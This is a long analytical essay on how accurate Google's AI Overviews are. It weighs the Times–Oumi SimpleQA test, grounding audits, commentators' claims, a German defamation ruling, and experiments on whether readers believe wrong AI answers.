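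HallOumi++ may also have been too strict. Agnoli and colleagues used the public version of HallOumi and compared 100 of its verdicts with human judgments. It accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76.1 percent) and rejected 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (90.9 percent). If HallOumi++ made mistakes at the same rates, the true share of supported claims in Oumi's test would be:

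(0.67 + 0.909 − 1)/(0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.86

That would leave 14 percent unsupported, not far from Xu and colleagues' 11 percent. The calculation is rough because HallOumi++ is a newer model, which Oumi describes as more accurate, and because the 100 statements were all about health.

Measured support rates depend heavily on the method. In Agnoli and colleagues' health audit, HallOumi found support for only 47.1 percent of the cited statements it could check, or an estimated 56.7 percent after a correction for its strictness. But health was the best-supported topic in Xu and colleagues' Washington University study. The health audit used longer, harder questions and counted a statement as supported only if the page attached to it backed it up, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited.

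### Which models have written AI Overviews since February 2026?

Gemini 3 became the default model for AI Overviews worldwide on 27 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Southern (2026) reported that Google added Gemini 3.8 Flash to Search in September, but only as an option for paying subscribers in AI Mode.

A more important change came on 12 November 2026, when Google announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen for Search worldwide in Stein's *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). It took over the hardest AI Overview questions. It is unclear which model answers the easier ones, or whether Google made smaller changes between January and November. Google also lists Gemini 4 Carbon as its "new frontier model in Search", but does not say whether this model writes any AI Overviews.

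| Date | Change or test | Accuracy on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Oumi's first round, Gemini 2 | 85% |
| 27 January 2026 | Gemini 3 becomes the default | |
| February 2026 | Oumi's second round, Gemini 3 | 91% |
| March–April 2026 | Xu and colleagues check claims on trending searches | Not tested |
| September 2026 | Agnoli and colleagues grade health answers | Not tested |
| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen takes over the hardest questions | |

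It isn't clear whether anyone has repeated Oumi's accuracy test since February. Neither of the later studies used SimpleQA, and both collected their overviews before Gemini 4 Hydrogen arrived.

The 91 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, or of the mix of models that Google uses in December 2026. Their accuracy may be higher. Between Oumi's two rounds, the error rate fell by two-fifths, from 15 to 9 percent, and another drop of two-fifths would bring it to 5.4 percent. But SimpleQA's questions are short, and Google may send few of them to the model it keeps for hard questions, so the score could be almost unchanged.

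The answers also change without announcement. Xu and colleagues' program often entered the same trending query on more than one day. When it got an AI Overview both times, the wording was identical in only 0.06 percent of cases, and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24 percent. Much of this change is expected for searches about the news, but it means a new test would have to grade new answers even if Google had kept the same model.

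## How did outside commentators read the figure?

Most outside commentators accepted Oumi's 9 percent error rate but disagreed about how bad it was. Many of them had money at stake. By the summer, some writers were using the figure in arguments about defamation, which Oumi's test didn't measure.

### The argument from scale

David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Ortiz that people should worry about the scale of AI Overviews rather than their accuracy rate. He called the wrong answers "misinformation operating at industrial scale". The technology blogger Lauren Weinstein made the same argument in *Why Google Search AI Overviews Are a "Misinformation Machine"* (2026), comparing the problem to people losing access to their Google accounts. Only a small share of users are locked out, but that is still a vast number of people, and it doesn't help them that everyone else can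 log in.

Landymore gave the boldest reading in a Futurism article, *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale*. He wrote that the scale of the misinformation "may be virtually unprecedented in human history" and that Google had created "a misinformation crisis".

The hourly estimate adds nothing to the error rate as a measure of quality, because any service as large as Google produces large numbers of both right and wrong answers. If 43 percent of searches show an AI Overview, the feature gives about 22 million wrong answers an hour and 223 million right ones. A rival that answered a tenth as many questions and got 28 percent of them wrong would give only 7 million wrong answers an hour, though each of its answers would be three times as likely to be wrong.

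Readers can also learn little from the count about what one person experiences. Twenty-two million wrong answers an hour is about 16 billion a month, or six or seven for each of the 2.5 billion monthly users Google reports. If Google had a tenth as many users who searched just as often, the count would be a tenth as large, but the average per user would be the same.

Counts are more useful for judging the total harm and how much effort to spend reducing it. Lowering the error rate by one percentage point would prevent about 2.5 million wrong answers an hour, again assuming overviews appear on 43 percent of searches. The total can also grow while the product improves. October's error rate of 15 percent, combined with Similarweb's display share of 15 percent from July 2025, gives 13 million wrong answers an hour. February's 9 percent and Similarweb's 43 percent from July 2026 give 22 million.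 The dates of the error rates and display shares don't match exactly, but the figures show how the total could rise by about 70 percent while the error rate fell by two-fifths. Bader is right that the accuracy rate alone would not show this increase.

Landymore's article doesn't support his comparative claim about human history. It gives a large number for AI Overviews but no count for any other source of false information, such as social media or ordinary search results. A raw count also gives the wrong opening year for a museum the same weight as the wrong dose of a medicine.

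### Is nine right answers in ten good enough?

Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable wrote that 9 percent didn't seem very "inaccurate". Pratik Verma, who runs the AI company Okahu, thought AI Overviews were about as accurate as any leading AI system, according to The Star's copy of the Times article. The Decoder described the overviews in its headline as "correct nine out of ten times".

There is a good case for this view. OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions to be hard for its models, and Google's error rate on them fell from 15 to 9 percent in four months. Faulty reference answers and grading mistakes may account for up to half of that 9 percent. Even Landymore conceded that the models are improving, though he added that Google had been willing to give the public the worse version first.

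But Verma's comparison shows only that Google isn't behind its competitors. People open a chatbot because they want an answer from AI, but AI Overviews appear above the search results whether people want them or not, so they could reasonably be held to a higher standard. Verma didn't recommend relying on the overviews. "Never trust one source," he told the Times. "Always compare what you get with another source." Anyone who follows that advice loses much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

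The chance of getting a wrong answer also grows with the number of overviews a person relies on. At 91 percent accuracy, someone who relies on ten overviews has a 61 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if errors are independent (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia University's business school, told Ortiz that many people know the accuracy is about 90 percent but still assume that each of their own queries will be answered correctly.

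Bader expects the error rate to keep falling but never reach zero, because he considers hallucination basic to how language models generate text. He says these systems predict likely words and don't look up facts. That describes a model working alone better than it describes AI Overviews, which draw on search results, but it still applies to cases like Yo-Yo Ma's, in which Google found the right page and Gemini got the answer wrong.

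### Answers that readers can't check

Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, was more concerned about the links. "How can you check?" he asked in The Star's copy of the article, referring to answers that are true but not supported by their linked sources. Danny Goodwin of Search Engine Land also thought sourcing might be the bigger problem.

A 9 percent error rate does more harm when wrong answers look like right ones, because readers can't pick out the bad answers and discard them. They have to check every answer or accept some errors. Poor links add to the harm by making checking slower.

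This reasoning is stronger than the statistic behind it, because a single unsupported claim makes an overview ungrounded, and that claim may have nothing to do with the question. In Agnoli and colleagues' health audit, well-supported overviews were no better than the rest, so better links would help readers catch errors but might not make them rarer. Koukoumidis also has a commercial reason to stress this problem, since HallOumi checks claims against sources.

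In *Google's AI answers are wrong 1 in 10 times* (Tom's Guide), Amanda Caswell likewise argued that how hard errors are to spot matters more than how many there are. But she wrote that most of the errors were "subtle", such as missing context or oversimplified explanations. Oumi's test couldn't have shown that, because GPT-5 checked only whether the overview gave one short fact correctly. Her conclusion may still be right, since a wrong year can be as hard to notice as missing context.

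### What publishers, Oumi and Google stand to gain

The New York Post covered the study in *Google's AI Overviews spew millions of false answers per hour* (2026). Its opening sentence cites a "bombshell analysis" for both the wrong answers and the claim that Google "siphons visitors and ad revenue" from news outlets, but Oumi did not measure visitors or revenue.

The Post quoted Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for more than 2,000 news outlets. She called AI Overviews "a disaster for publishers who rely on clicks" and said they also let users down. The Post disclosed that her group represents it. Coffey held this view long before the study. In July 2025 she called Google's use of news content "parasitic", according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025).

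Her two complaints are separate. If AI Overviews were never wrong, readers would have even less reason to click through to a news site, which could hurt publishers more than the current product does. Publishers can use the error rate to appeal to the public, but correcting the errors wouldn't solve their business problems.

That business depends heavily on Google. In April 2024, just before the American launch of AI Overviews, 32.5 percent of The New York Times's organic traffic came from Google, or around 250 million visits, as Digiday reported at the time. Xu and colleagues point out that the pages an overview cites can lose advertising revenue while Google's own ads stay on the results page. Publishers expect further losses from a feature that lets people ask follow-up questions inside an overview, according to Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's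 AI search overhaul*. Jessie Willms, who co-founded a newsletter on search for journalists, described a growing feeling that Google is "not a partner but a competitor" in CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026). (The same article gives the error count as hundreds of thousands an hour, where the Times had written "every minute".)

The Times commissioned a test of a company that competes with it for readers, and Oumi, the start-up that ran the test, had a product to sell. In Oumi's account of the study, Webb calls the reader "a David to Google's Goliath". Google has an interest in a low error rate because it earns money from ads on the results page, and a high rate makes regulation and lawsuits more likely.

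These interests are easier to see in the wording than in the numbers. SimpleQA is public, so another group could repeat the test. But Oumi chose to call an overview "untrustworthy" because of one unsupported claim, and the Post chose to call a wrong date "fake news".

Publishers may also be contributing to the problem by blocking AI crawlers, which can leave AI systems with worse sources. In Fast Company Middle East's *Publishers can't control AI answers. They can't ignore them either*, Isis Blachez of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, said that most highly rated sites blocked many AI crawlers, while most low-quality sites gave them full access. Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, including copyright and the lack of payment.

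### Were the errors lies?

The Times had written of "erroneous answers" and "inaccuracies", but Ars Technica's headline was "Testing suggests Google's AI Overviews tell millions of lies per hour". Other outlets then attributed the accusation of lying to the research itself, as ProPakistani did in *New Study Says Google AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026). PCMag, in a headline Webb lists among the coverage, wrote that Google's summaries "Are Regularly Lying to You, Report Finds".

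One of HallOumi++'s labels for claims is "lie", but Webb doesn't report how many claims received it. A model that compares text with sources can't detect an intention to deceive.

Commenters on Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026) argued over the word "lies" in the title. One wrote that a lie has to be intentional and that AI has no intent. Another replied that its training supplies the intent, because Gemini emphasizes what Google's executives want. A third cited a Merriam-Webster definition of "lie" that covers false statements made without intent to deceive.

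Another commenter argued that presenting a guess as a fact is a lie of omission, because it conceals that the answer isn't known. Someone replied that this would turn sincere mistakes into lies, including the old belief, attributed to Aristotle, that flies have four legs. On another forum, a reader commenting on return2ozma's post *Testing suggests Google's AI Overviews tell millions of lies per hour* argued that language models pursue goals consistently enough to have intentions, but agreed that their designers hadn't built them to deceive.

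The headline is defensible under the dictionary definition of "lie", but most people hear the word as an accusation of deceit. Oumi's test provides no evidence of deceit, because GPT-5 only compared answers with a key. The argument about omission is stronger when applied to Google, which knows that some overviews are wrong and presents them in the same confident style as the rest. Google warns users that AI can make mistakes, but the warning doesn't identify which answers are doubtful.

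### The German ruling on false AI Overviews

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews and issued an interim injunction. The court had heard the case on 23 April, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

*Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that when people searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond followed by "scam", a word Google's autocomplete suggested, the AI Overview stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. Gemini had confused the two publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected them to those companies, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's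 AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

German courts had limited search engines' liability because the engines only help people find what others have published. The Munich court decided that this protection doesn't cover AI Overviews, which combine and evaluate sources to make new statements of Google's own. The Times had made a similar point in April, when it wrote that the feature helped turn Google "from a curator of information into a publisher".

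Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that an overview is understandable on its own, and compared it to a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable even if nobody reads the full article. Checking the links would also have helped little, since they didn't contain the accusation. This is a clearer example of Koukoumidis's complaint than any in the Times article. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

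Connor's report doesn't mention the Times–Oumi analysis, but several others do:

| Source | What it took from the analysis | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | 91% accuracy, 56% of correct answers ungrounded, millions of errors an hour | Treats ungrounded correct answers as the problem the court addressed |
| *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* | "Roughly 10 percent" of results inaccurate | Doesn't name the analysis |

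Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* made its own estimate of "well over 2 billion" wrong answers a year by multiplying 2 billion monthly users by 12 and taking 9 percent of the result. This assumes each user sees one overview a month, and Engadget called the estimate extremely conservative. If overviews appear on 43 percent of searches, the total would be about 194 billion, some ninety times as many.

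The Decoder called 91 percent "solid enough for everyday use by most people" but warned that errors at Google's scale could become a serious legal problem if enough of them defame someone. The Batch argued, without that condition, that an error rate of about 10 percent, if it holds, could expose AI providers to a significant risk of litigation. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* went further and wrote that the Times article supports the court's findings.

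Oumi's estimate doesn't show how much legal risk Google faces from false statements in AI Overviews. That risk depends on how many overviews make damaging false claims about identifiable people or businesses, and Oumi has no figure for that. The court ruled on particular statements about two companies, while Oumi tested questions about matters such as dates and names. Giving the wrong opening year for a museum, for example, isn't defamatory. Still, even a tiny share of defamatory answers could produce many cases. If one wrong answer in a million were defamatory, 22 million wrong answers an hour would include about 530 defamatory ones a day.

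Google responded to the ruling by saying that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. Oumi's estimate of 91 percent accuracy is consistent with that, but high average accuracy is no defense for a false accusation against a particular company.

### Common Sense Media's risk assessment

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, gave Google's AI search features its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", in July. Its researchers ran their own tests between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. The assessment, *Google Search* (2026), doesn't cite the Times–Oumi analysis.

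AI Overviews were accurate 85 to 90 percent of the time on questions with known answers, such as who holds an office or a sports record. This is close to Oumi's 91 percent, but many of these facts change over time, and SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change. The sample also appears to have been small, since the tests of accuracy on current events used 280 prompts, divided between AI Overviews and AI Mode and among several types of question.

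Results were worse on other types of questions. Both features were fully accurate on only about 75 percent of questions about news from the previous few days. AI Overviews corrected false assumptions in questions only about half the time. When asked about a Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy "last Thursday", an overview described a unanimous decision in a case that didn't exist. SimpleQA has no questions designed to test this weakness, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how Google handles questions with false assumptions.

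Common Sense Media calls average accuracy "the wrong measure" for a product that people use as their default source of answers. It argues that users need to be able to trust the answer in front of them, and that wrong answers look just like right ones. It based the overall rating on how severe and how likely each harm is, so that good performance on easy questions couldn't cancel out dangerous failures. For example, AI Overviews offered a hotline or medical referral in only 58 percent of the 214 tests in which the researchers thought one was clearly needed. Weighing errors by their consequences avoids the main weakness of the hourly estimate, which counts every wrong answer equally.

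In its assessment, Common Sense Media also argues from scale. It estimates that about 38,000 of Google's 270 million American users die by suicide each year, and calculates that a system that recognized 95 percent of crisis searches would still miss about 1,900 a year if "even a meaningful fraction" of those people made such a search. But 1,900 is 5 percent of 38,000, so the figure assumes that every one of them made one such search. Like the Times's estimate, the calculation leaves out the share of cases to which the error rate applies.

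## Do the wrong answers mislead readers, and would ordinary results do better?

The hourly estimate counts the wrong answers Google displays, not the people who believe them. In experiments, wrong AI answers mislead many of the people who see them, but far from all. It is still unknown whether people would do better without AI Overviews, because no published experiment appears to compare real overviews with ordinary results and check what people got right.

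A wrong answer does harm only if someone sees the overview, reads the part with the error and believes it. They must also leave it unchecked, or check it against a page with the same mistake, and then they usually have to act on the false belief or pass it on. Fewer people reach each successive step, and the evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones.

### Do people read the overviews?

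The best evidence that people use the overviews comes from a field experiment in Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). Americans used a Chrome extension on their desktop computers for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 randomly chosen participants, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages.

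On searches that triggered an overview, participants who could see it averaged 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, not counting ads. Those who couldn't see it averaged 0.61, so the overviews reduced clicks by 38 percent. They also raised the share of searches without any such click from 54 to 72 percent. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved alike. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8 percent.

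The overviews therefore changed what people did on at least 18 of every 100 searches that showed one. Many of these people probably read the answer and stopped there. But an overview at the top also pushes the links down the page, so some people may not have scrolled to them. Overviews that appeared lower on the page had no effect on clicks.

In the experiment, Overviews appeared on 42 percent of participants' searches, higher than the rough estimate of 30 percent for February 2026. However, the participants were American desktop users recruited through a survey site.

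### Few clicks mean little checking, not belief

People rarely open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) looked at what people did after each Google search in its browsing records from March 2025:

| Next action | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | |
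| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Pew's data alone can't show that the summaries caused these differences, because Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Pew's researchers, controlled for the type of query and each person's habits. The differences remained, though the researchers make no causal claim. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so it will have misclassified some of the pages people saw in March.

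People, then, opened neither a source nor an ordinary result next on about 91 percent of visits to pages with a summary. They could have been checking the summary on only a small share of visits, especially since many clicks have other purposes, such as buying something or reading more.

But people who don't click don't necessarily believe the summary. They may have skipped it, doubted it and searched again, or already known the answer. On both kinds of page, the most common outcome was that people went elsewhere on Google or left for another site without clicking a result. Others may have found the correct answer on the results page, as Stephen Punwasi did when he looked up Hulk Hogan's death. If he had stopped there, Pew would have recorded no click for him, although the overview hadn't fooled him.

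Ending the session is just as ambiguous. Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, which could mean that they were satisfied or had given up.

### How often people believe a wrong answer

AI Overviews usually state their answers without expressing doubt, and people treat such statements as confident ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave 25 people trivia questions about obscure capital cities. Participants saw only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90 percent of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" about as often. When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

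In another version, 25 new participants saw complete answers and lost a point whenever they relied on a wrong one. They still relied on confidently worded wrong answers 73 percent of the time. That rate is probably higher than it would be for AI Overviews, because the researchers picked questions people were unlikely to know and showed no search results that might have contradicted the AI. Relying on an answer in a game also isn't quite the same as believing it. *Rel-A.I* (2024), which Sap also co-wrote, distinguishes reliance, which researchers can observe in what people do, from trust, which also involves their state of mind.

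Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one at Washington University, measured opinions directly in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 Americans mock results pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone given the same topic saw the same 12 results, but most also saw an AI summary that mentioned only benefits or only harms. The summaries contained only information from the results, yet they moved average attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale toward the side they presented.

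The effect is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It shows that a summary can change minds even when the other side of the argument is on the same page. But participants couldn't click on anything, and an attitude toward raw milk is different from a factual belief, such as when a museum opened.

Landymore supported his claim of a "misinformation crisis" by citing a finding that people followed wrong AI advice nearly 80 percent of the time. That figure matches an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, part of a series with more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). In that experiment, 359 people could consult a chatbot. They followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent when it was wrong, according to Futurism. These rates exclude cases in which participants did not use the chatbot.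 Unlike the chatbot, AI Overviews also reach people who never asked for AI, and they appear above other results.

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to showing people a wrong AI Overview. Participants used a search page to answer one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain. (A review of the evidence by Cochrane, a medical research network, found that it doesn't.) One group of 88 saw ten ordinary links. Another group of 81 also saw an overview by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer.

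Of the people shown only ordinary links, 65.9 percent answered correctly, compared with 43.2 percent of those shown the wrong overview. The wrong overview produced about 23 extra wrong answers per 100 people, with a margin of error of roughly 15 either way. Another 34 per 100 would have been wrong anyway. The two groups were about equally confident, but only 64.2 percent of those shown the wrong overview opened at least one result, compared with 85.2 percent of those shown only links.

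The effect seems to depend heavily on the question. Only 9 of 85 people wrongly answered that melatonin doesn't help with jet lag, even though about two-thirds of the study's participants saw a wrong overview. (A third group had the same kind of overview plus a chatbot that coached them in checking sources.) Most people were wrong on the other two questions, where the correct answer was no. Result snippets with only a "yes" answer were about twice as common as those with only a "no", so the other results may have helped people reject the wrong overview about melatonin and accept the wrong ones about the other treatments.

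Multiplying the hourly estimate by 23 percent would be a mistake. These participants had been asked a question and had a reason to read the page closely, and three medical questions can't represent everything people search for.

There is even less evidence about what people do afterward. In the mock-page experiment, summaries about harms lowered people's stated intention to consume the product, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect. The experiment didn't measure what participants later ate or drank. Sap told Ortiz that he worries about wrong health answers endangering people, but that this is hard to study without knowing what people type into Google.

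### Would ordinary results have been better?

The Decoder objected that the Times–Oumi analysis doesn't show whether people would have gotten better answers from ordinary search results, since websites can be wrong too. Oumi measured how often overviews were wrong, but the harm they do depends on what people would have believed without them.

The errors reported in the Times article differ in whether a reader could have picked them up without AI. Wikipedia could have misled someone about the Bob Marley Museum, but Gemini itself added the error about Yo-Yo Ma.

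Two studies compare the answers available in AI summaries and ordinary search results, but neither tests how readers interpret them. In July 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to several search engines. AI summaries failed to challenge the falsehood more often than the first page of ordinary results did. But that finding combines Google, whose overviews debunked most of the claims, with DuckDuckGo and Bing, whose summaries failed most of the time. NPR also counted a page of links as a success if even one relevant result didn't repeat the falsehood, though a reader might never open that result. Google called the questions "rare" and disagreed with the method.

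The other comparison, *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026), used yes-or-no questions in Chinese. When the correct answer was yes, three AI overview systems were right more than 82 percent of the time, close to the rate for search engines. When the correct answer was no, they were right less than 60 percent of the time, closer to the rate for language models working alone. If Google's overviews have the same weakness, they could be worse than ordinary search results for people checking false rumors and about as good for those checking true ones.

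Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of SUVs by comparing cargo space with length, using either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI group was faster, and about as accurate when the tool's information was reliable. For one vehicle, the tool tended to report the cargo space with the seats up instead of down, and people relied too much on the wrong figure. In a second experiment, color-coded warnings on doubtful information helped people catch such errors. But the tool replaced the search results, whereas an AI Overview appears above them, and GPT-3.5 is now very old.

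Correct answers have to count in the comparison too. Let *e* be the error rate. Suppose that a correct overview raises the share of people who end up with the right answer by *g* percentage points, compared with ordinary results, and that a wrong one lowers it by *l* points. Overviews then leave people better informed on average if:

(1 − *e*)*g* > *el*

At an error rate of 9 percent, there are about ten correct overviews for every wrong one, so the gain from a correct overview (*g*) has to be only about a tenth of the loss from a wrong one (*l*) to offset it. If the loss is 23 points, as in the experiment by Bink and colleagues, the gain has to be only about 2.3 points.

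Shaw and Nave's research, which Landymore cited as a warning, also implies that fairly accurate AI would help people on average. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people were right about 46 percent of the time without AI, 71 percent with a correct AI answer and 31 percent with a wrong one. With AI that was right 91 percent of the time, they would have averaged about 67 percent. But the study compared AI with no assistance, and Google's ordinary results are much better than no assistance.

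The calculation can't settle whether ordinary results would do better, because the possible gain from overviews depends on the question. If ordinary results already lead 98 percent of people to the right answer, a correct overview can raise that share by at most 2 percentage points. The gain could be much larger on obscure questions, where people might give up before finding the right page.

Participants in the field experiment rated the quality of information on Google about the same with and without overviews, and more than 95 percent in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. User satisfaction also doesn't settle whether wrong answers mislead readers, because people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain about it.

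### The experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could randomly assign people to Google pages with or without the overview, as Agarwal and Sen did, and give them questions drawn from real searches, with known answers. The overviews would have to be Google's own, with their usual mix of right and wrong answers. Participants would need to be free to click, search again or give up, and would then report their answer and how sure they were. Researchers should count "I don't know" separately, because an overview may lead some people who would have given up to a right answer and others to a wrong one.

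The experiment would have to be fairly large. If about 90 percent of people answered correctly with ordinary results, researchers would need roughly 3,500 independent answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need more if each participant answered several questions.
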